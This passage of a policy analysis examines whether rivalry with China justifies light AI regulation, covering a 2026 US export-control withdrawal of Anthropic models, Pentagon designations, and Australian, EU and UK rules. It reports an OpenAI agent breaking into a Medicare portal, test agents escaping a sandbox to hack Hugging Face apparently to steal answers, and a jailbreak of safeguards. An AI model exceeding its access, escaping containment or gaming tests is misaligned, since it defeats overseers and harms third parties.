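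Opponents of American rules can still argue more narrowly that China won't accept limits on frontier development for the sake of safety. So far it has imposed few. In late 2024 more than a dozen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May, but these were voluntary. Zhang expects the government to act decisively once a danger becomes clear, and worries that with advanced AI this could be too late. The government can act quickly, as it did in the platform campaign, when it took two days to stop Ant's listing, which would have been the largest in history.

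## When security powers are used to restrain AI companies

The American government abruptly stopped an AI product in June 2026. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took its two most advanced models offline worldwide that night. AI companies had spent years telling officials that their technology would decide the contest with China, usually to get lighter rules, faster permits or contracts. Officials who believe this have a reason to control the companies as well as to free them from restrictions.

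### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that week. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had given to only a few customers because of the model's hacking abilities, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The letter ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says disabling both models for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying.

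The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it immediately needs an export licence, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The legal theory has a gap, because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far.

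The two sides also disagreed about the danger. According to David Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little to check either account against.

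The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned the next day, having been unavailable to most customers for nearly three weeks. Scott Alexander had estimated that state safety rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the order mainly interrupted sales, though it also kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the company's best models. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The administration issued the order even though it had used this argument against state laws.

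### Pre-release access and "de facto licensing"

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for checking new models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describe how it should work:

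1. Security agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

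The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The administration has not published the detailed framework, which it says it finished on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October by the national security law site Lawfare, lists what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a company may share a model with a foreign government. The last question affects safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute helped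 test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that companies now need permission in practice, although no law requires it. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that after June every developer knew what could happen to a company that refused a request. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

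The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary programme an involuntary system of preapproval. The GPT-5.6 episode weakens the suspicion that the government was only punishing Anthropic in June, since the government also held back a competitor's model. However, it gave Anthropic an order, while it sent OpenAI a request.

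Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt at mandatory licensing that had no basis in a statute. The administration left courts little to decide because it could plausibly rely on export control law against Anthropic, and because OpenAI agreed to wait.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view of the order. It argues that any workable system of mandatory review would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. On this view, the order created the most useful part of a licensing system but not the power to refuse a licence. The June letter showed that the Commerce Department could supply that power.

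### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government had already used a security power against Anthropic for almost the opposite reason. In February officials objected that the company was too restrictive, whereas in June they thought it had been too careless with a model.

The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree.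 If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI's capabilities. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

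| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | The designation was illegal | The designation was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reasons | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism, gave it no chance to respond first and had no real evidence that it would sabotage Claude | The Pentagon had enough support for seeing a security risk, and weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job |

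Both rulings can stand because they concern separate orders. The government made this point to the appeals court in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The laws are also worded differently, as the defence law is about sabotage by an adversary, while the 2018 law covers sabotage by anyone.

The judges disagreed about how far to trust the government. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, had called Claude "a fundamental black box". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's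 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Rao's concern is reasonable, since an army can't inspect a model's reasoning and shouldn't have to wait for it to fail. But it applies to every large AI model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. It is also hard to believe that Hegseth feared sabotage when he had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude. The Pentagon could have bought another model without any designation, as the California judge acknowledged. The designation also restricted what other defence contractors could do.

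On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The case was still open in November.

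### What no agency could do to a platform

No American agency could have blocked a new Facebook feed on national security grounds. The FBI and CISA could warn platforms about foreign accounts, but the companies often did nothing. The government's strongest powers depended on foreign ownership, so they applied to TikTok but not Instagram. Even so, judges blocked Trump's 2020 ban on TikTok.

Part of the difference is technical. Unlike a video feed, an AI model resembles the goods that export law already covers, because it can help someone break into a power company's computers. Free speech law may also protect developers less than platforms. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment safeguards.

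Security powers work faster than lawsuits. The Commerce Department got Fable offline within hours, whereas juries did not find against social media platforms until 2026, over designs that had been in use for years. If Fable really had given attackers a working weapon, a court case lasting months would have been too slow. Security powers are also stronger than the new state laws. California's SB 53, for example, makes developers disclose risks but gives no official the power to stop a release that looks dangerous.

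Such an order protects people less when similar models are available elsewhere. An essay in Lawfare calls America's chip controls a cautionary tale because Chinese developers narrowed the gap anyway. It reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models. If such models can soon do what Fable does, withdrawing Fable delays access to those capabilities by only a few months. That delay is still useful if banks and utilities use it to repair their software, which is the best argument for giving trusted partners early access.

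The problems come from secrecy and discretion. Because the letter didn't describe the concern, Anthropic couldn't answer it and other developers couldn't learn what standard to meet. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, counts one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials who can block a company's revenue could start with requests about safety and later make requests about speech. Justice Alito's argument about platforms is stronger here, because a developer waiting for permission to sell its main product depends far more on the government's goodwill than a platform does.

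Courts give companies limited protection. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies, so companies are left mainly with constitutional claims. Anthropic could challenge the supply-chain designations more fully, but the first ruling on their legality took more than five months. The June restrictions ended in under three weeks, too soon for a court to review them properly.

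RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the development as the securitisation of frontier AI and objects that it leaves most people with no say. Only a handful of officials had to agree to it, as with the chip controls. Critics and Anthropic, the affected company, largely agree on the remedy. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation that would also bind future administrations, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Such a law would still let the government act almost as quickly, because it could restrict a model first and explain why soon afterwards.

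### Proposals that accept rivalry

Several proposals in 2026 would slow AI development more openly, and each has to address the objection that China will not stop. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development carried out by AI systems. The proposal does not ask America to slow down alone, so little would change until the tools exist and China agrees to use them.

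Amodei's November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts with domestic measures. Besides the wait of 60 to 90 days, it includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause and has long wanted tighter chip controls. Together, these positions amount to a strategy for China in which the US keeps its lead by denying China chips, then gives up some of that lead for safety. The weakness is that two or three such waits could use up most of the lead if the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

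Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often to keep out competitors. Large companies could afford outside testing more easily than small ones. But a compulsory wait hurts the company with the strongest model most, and in late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders. Sacks had also defended the June order. He apparently accepts that the government may stop a model, so his disagreement with Amodei is partly about whether Congress should specify in law when it can do so.

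The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill is the most vulnerable to the objection about China, because an American law can't by itself bind a laboratory in Beijing. Its supporters can reply that building superintelligence first is no advantage if nobody can control it, and that China's government has shown few signs of racing to build it. Neither reply would do much to reassure someone who thinks Beijing would start racing as soon as America stopped. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the development most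 likely to draw China into a race.

Trump's position shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". In the early November remark, the objection about China only limits how far guardrails may set America back, which would leave room for a rule that takes a few days. It would rule out Amodei's 60-day wait only if Trump thought that delay put America far behind.

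### Talks with China and a missile treaty

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI, with modest results. Their envoys met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted, and it included no inspections. Neither government has agreed to limit how capable its companies' models may become.

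Bitter rivals have accepted real limits before. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The treaty had detailed terms for checking compliance:

- Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and inspectors visited the sites to check the figures.
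- Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed.
- For 13 years, each side could inspect declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end.
- Inspectors stayed permanently outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile that included a stage very similar to part of a banned one.
- Neither side could interfere with the other's spy satellites.

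The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks in 1983 when American missiles began to arrive in Europe. They reached a deal because each feared the other's missiles, which could strike within minutes, and because inspectors could count the missiles. Each also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war.

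Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could count chips and visit data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and the largest data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. But the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything. The value of cheating matters even more than how easily it can be detected. Inspectors would have to catch almost every violation if a lead of a few months would bring lasting dominance, but could miss some without disaster if it would not. People who believe most strongly that the race is decisive therefore have the most to gain from a treaty and need the strictest one.

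The missile treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The American government said Russia had built a banned missile, and Trump also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many as it liked.

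## Governments that tightened social media rules while easing AI rules

In 2025, Australia, the European Union and Britain each dropped or postponed AI rules while getting tougher on social media. All three deal with the same technology companies as the United States, but none is a contender for the lead in frontier AI. If fear of losing that lead to China were the main reason governments go easy on AI developers, these three would be expected to have gone ahead with strict AI rules.

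### Australia's minimum age of 16

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Companies must keep under-16s off, and neither children nor parents face penalties. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), a platform that systematically fails to do this can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), and the government plans to double that maximum.

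The early results were modest. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 around the time the law took effect and again about three months later. Xinhua reports that the share with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the law had kept them or opened new ones, which the commissioner blamed on weak age checks. She was already investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

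The survey covers only the first few months, but it is better evidence of what children do than Meta's own figures, which look more impressive. GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026) reports that the company had blocked 1,059,000 Instagram accounts and 477,000 Facebook accounts by the end of November 2026. These are accounts rather than children, and a blocked child can open another one. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the survey also found no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there was no sign that they had replaced social media with chatbots.

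iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compared the limit to a minimum drinking age. That is a fair defence of a law that some people disobey, but social media use fell by only about four percentage points.

Other governments acted before the results were known. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech in July 2026, that more than 20 countries had introduced social media age limits or were doing so. Indonesia began restricting under-16s' accounts in March 2026. France's National Assembly had voted in January for a minimum age of 15, Denmark's government had agreed on the same age with other parties, and Spain's prime minister had proposed 16.

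### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Eight days before the age limit took effect, the same Australian government put its plan for strict AI rules on hold. Ed Husic, a former industry minister, had proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, including testing and human oversight. The government's National AI Plan instead relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute that could only give advice. The plan gave business what it wanted, according to Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the change "a major reversal".

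The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had argued that August for a pause on the guardrails. The commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. That figure is AI's total benefit, and the guardrails could have put only some of it at risk.

Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, explained the decision in his *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*, saying that one large AI act could duplicate existing rules and fall behind the technology. He also said America and China were in a "contest for supremacy" in AI. He wanted AI to "strengthen Australian autonomy" and make the economy more resilient, and didn't conclude that Australia had to deregulate to help America win. Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, used the AI race to argue for more investment and strategic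 independence in his *Tom Hughes Oration 2026*.

Ayres denied that the government was afraid of scaring off investors. In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, he said its main reason was that existing laws and expert advice were "the right approach to keeping Australians safe". Asked the same day in *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30* what had persuaded the government to drop tougher rules, he again mentioned safety, then "capturing the economic opportunity". The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had been more direct earlier in the year. The Nightly's *Minister Tim Ayres says job fears shouldn't hold Australia back* quotes his aim to "capitalise on the huge gains on offer, not just set guardrails".

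### After the Medicare breach

Australia had begun to change its approach to AI by July 2026. In his speech, Albanese asked listeners to "imagine if the world had acted a decade ago" on social media, and promised binding national standards for AI. He argued that Australia had bargaining power because AI companies needed its land and energy, but would lose it once they had built their data centres. He also warned that legislating for every possible risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether".

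The standards he announced that day mostly covered copyright and data centres' location, power and water. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, Karvelas asked Ayres whether Husic had been right about guardrails after all. Ayres replied that the planned law was for large data centres.

That September, the government revealed that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had learned of the breach only in August and had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

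On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator with the power to penalise AI companies. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six standards for them:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
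- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the technology and rules change

Officials will also consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Compulsory independent assessment would go further than California's SB 53.

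The government was already planning an AI law, but the breach probably explains why that law grew from covering data centres to covering the safety of the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had made one part of this easy by telling parliament in October that they would welcome compulsory reporting of breaches by their agents. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

### The European Union's delay

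The EU passed the world's most extensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing parts of the act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments provisionally agreed on new dates. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring would apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Parliament and the governments had to formally approve the change before 2 August 2026 to stop the first original deadline from taking effect.

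The Commission's practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also gave an economic reason, saying European companies were "often held back by layers of rigid rules". More than 40 chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July.

The negotiators left the duties of frontier developers largely unchanged. Since August 2025 the act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. A government worried about losing a race to superintelligence would have wanted to relax these rules first. The EU instead postponed rules that mostly affect businesses that use AI, which makes more sense if it was worried about costs and adoption.

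Meanwhile, the Commission kept enforcing the Digital Services Act against platforms. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the law because they were addictive. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. A week after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the European Parliament passed an advisory resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, with parents able to consent from 13.

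### Britain's postponed AI bill

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography or content encouraging suicide have had to use effective age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The government consulted in 2026 on an age limit like Australia's.

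Labour had also promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning the 2024 election, it repeatedly postponed the bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By that summer they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, delaying the rules by at least another year. The EU was not postponing its own rules for frontier developers.

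That same February, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the change would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". He also said it would protect people from those who wanted to use AI against them. The renaming did not itself ease regulation, because the institute had no power to regulate companies before the change. It still tests frontier models.

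### Three kinds of reason

The table sorts the reasons for easing or postponing AI rules, including the reported ones.

| Government | Security race | Economic competitiveness | US pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ayres mentioned the US–China contest, but as a reason for autonomy | Productivity, investment and jobs | None given publicly |
| European Union | None given for the delay | Rules that hold back European companies | Officials insisted that Europe sets its own digital rules |
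| Britain | None given for postponing the bill | Growth and attracting AI companies | A reported wish to stay close to the Trump administration |

Economic competitiveness is the only reason that appears in all three rows. European leaders do describe AI as a race. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that "the AI race is far from being over". She was talking mainly about industry, investment and the use of AI, so this was closer to a race for adoption than a race for military dominance.

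The column on US pressure is the least reliable, because few ministers would admit to giving in to a foreign government. They had reasons to avoid a quarrel. Australia had agreed to develop a technology deal with the United States, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, and Britain signed one in September 2025. But American officials also attacked European platform rules, sometimes more fiercely than the AI Act, and the EU kept enforcing them. US pressure therefore can't by itself explain why governments treated AI more gently, though it may have been decisive where ministers already doubted their own rules.

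A better explanation is that governments expected different things from the two industries. By 2025 social media was an established business, largely owned abroad, and parents were blaming it for harm to their children. Governments hoped AI would bring new data centres, higher productivity and perhaps domestic AI companies. A minister could restrict Instagram without losing much investment, but had to worry that strict AI rules would lead companies to build in another country.

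Governments treated AI products for the public much like social media when those products did the kind of harm people already associated with social media, which supports this explanation. In February 2026 Britain said it would close a gap that left some chatbots outside the Online Safety Act. European negotiators took the package that delayed other AI rules and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Australia said it would restrict such "nudify" apps in the same plan that dropped the guardrails.

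### How much the comparison can show

These cases show that a government can ease AI rules without thinking it is in a security race. American AI companies would therefore probably have won some concessions even if China had no AI industry. The race argument may still have mattered in the United States, where President Trump set up a team of lawyers to challenge state AI laws. None of the three governments did the same. Albanese also wanted one national approach instead of different state rules, but he proposed binding standards as part of it.

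Rivalry with China could also have affected these countries indirectly. If American officials press allies to relax their rules because they believe in the race, an Australian or British minister may comply without sharing that belief. Companies that find lighter rules in America can also threaten to invest there instead.

South Korea is a counterexample. It wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, yet in December 2024 it passed a general AI law with duties for high-impact uses and very large models. The law took effect in January 2026, a month after Australia decided against having a general AI law. The South Korean government did soften the law by promising at least a year without fines.

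Three governments are a small sample, and they didn't decide independently. They deal with the same American companies and president, and Ayres told the ABC that Australia was watching how other governments responded. Their decisions also differed. Australia dropped a proposal, Britain postponed one, and the EU delayed parts of a law that remained stricter than anything Congress had passed.

Australia's change of mind may be the most useful evidence, because it involves the same government at two points in time. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the US–China contest that Ayres had described continued, and Australia still wanted AI investment. The difference was that an AI agent had broken into a government website and its developer had taken months to report it.

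## Which lessons of platform regulation survive the race argument

When Albanese asked Australians to imagine that the world had acted on social media a decade ago, he assumed that early rules would have helped. Americans are divided on that, even within the political right. Some think light rules in the 1990s made their country dominant online and want similar rules for AI, while others think those rules let companies escape responsibility for the harm they did.

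### Two readings of the 1990s

Two days after President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, Fox News published an opinion piece defending the order. In *China races ahead on AI*, Maginnis (2025) argues that Washington largely resisted heavy state or local regulation of the internet in the 1990s and that this "helped America dominate the digital age".

Light rules probably helped American platforms, but they can't explain the platforms' dominance by themselves. The timing suggests that they helped, since Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, and Facebook and YouTube, which started in 2004 and 2005, relied on posts they could never have checked one by one. But the European Union adopted its own liability shield in 2000, for services that removed illegal material once they knew about it, and Europe produced no platform of comparable size. American start-ups also had more venture capital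 and a huge market that shared one language. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance grew under far stricter control of speech in China, which also kept many foreign competitors out.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published the opposite reading three days later. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, argues that Section 230 "effectively left social media companies unaccountable" and that overriding state AI laws without federal standards would repeat the mistake. Platforms did use Section 230 to defeat many lawsuits, but the First Amendment also protected them, and neither barred Congress from passing a privacy law.

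Dorsey also uses the race with China to argue for regulation, on the grounds that China can compel people to use AI but America has to persuade them, and so needs rules that make AI trustworthy. Dorsey cites surveys in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, and in which three in four people said they would trust AI more if it had safeguards such as regulation. Social media is an awkward precedent, because most American adults still used Facebook after a decade of scandals. A hospital choosing software for diagnosis may be more careful than someone opening an app, so the argument is more convincing for businesses than for consumers.

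The two writers agree on more than their readings of history suggest. Like Dorsey, Maginnis thinks that Washington "waited too long to act" on privacy, monopolies and manipulation online, and wants clear federal guardrails for AI. They differ mainly in that Dorsey wants Congress to set federal standards before it overrides state laws. Both could be right about the 1990s, since a legal shield can help an industry grow while leaving the people the industry harms without a remedy.

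### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the timing problem now named after him. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to choose the right rules. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and companies depend on it that controlling it is hard. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog that favours light regulation, adds that people quickly make new tools part of their lives and then expect better ones.

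Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, thinks the dilemma is real but that governments often cope with it. Rare disasters in civil aviation and nuclear power are hard to predict, but governments have managed these risks fairly well because a limited number of skilled organisations run the equipment and can build in several layers of protection. He says governments have more trouble when the harm depends on how people behave, as with the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents. He also lists AI among the technologies defined so loosely that a rule can easily miss its target.

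Frontier AI has features of both groups. A few companies train the leading models in large data centres, which makes control easier, but the models have many uses and anyone can copy released weights.

A race makes both halves of the dilemma worse. Early on, a badly chosen rule does more harm, because a rival may gain ground while legislators correct it. Later, a company may have defenders in the armed forces as well as among its customers. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude for only about two years when the Pentagon considered forcing Anthropic to supply it. Companies can also use the race argument at both stages, saying first that it is too early to burden a new technology and later that the country can't do without it.

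Collingridge's answer was to prefer reversible decisions. Parson similarly wants controls that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to California's SB 53, which it presents as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before choosing stricter rules.

### Act before the industry is entrenched

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and American regulators allowed both purchases. TikTok had changed the market by the time a judge decided the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta in 2025, and the commission lost. Legislators who wanted to separate the companies in 2021 faced opposition from some of the richest businesses in the world.

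California had a chance to act earlier on AI with SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. They exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the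 incident, though he was running for Congress and stood to benefit from that claim. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in the sandbox.

The race objection is that a rule written in 2024 might have slowed American companies with the wrong requirements just as Chinese developers were catching up. SB 53, which California passed a year later, shows that legislators can get requirements wrong, because its definition of a reportable incident didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The law requires a yearly review of which models and companies it covers, but not of how it defines an incident.

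Governments should therefore still act early, but with rules that impose little burden and whose details an agency can revise. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recommends giving agencies a limited power to make such revisions. The case for acting early is weaker for a long compulsory wait, because correcting the rule later doesn't give companies back the time they lost.

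### Do not grant broad immunity

Congress took 22 years to make its first major exception to Section 230 immunity. An industry that has built its business on immunity will fight to keep it, so granting immunity is a poor choice for a technology whose harms are still uncertain.

AI developers don't have such a shield. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, although the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has ruled on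 these claims yet.

In the suit, Bonta asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Bonta's other requests could matter much more. He wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants court orders requiring it to change its practices.

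Opponents of liability can make a reasonable race argument. A company that fears huge damages may delay a release, while a Chinese developer that gives its model away may have nothing in America for a court to seize. But lawsuits usually follow harm and don't impose a fixed wait on every new model. An American business can also be sued over how it uses a Chinese model.

This lesson holds almost unchanged, although it allows narrow protections. President Trump's proposal to stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes would probably not have protected OpenAI in this case, because the company's own agents carried out the attack during its test. The proposal could protect a developer whose customer used a model to hack a hospital, even if the developer had ignored warnings. A narrower version could protect only developers that had taken reasonable precautions.

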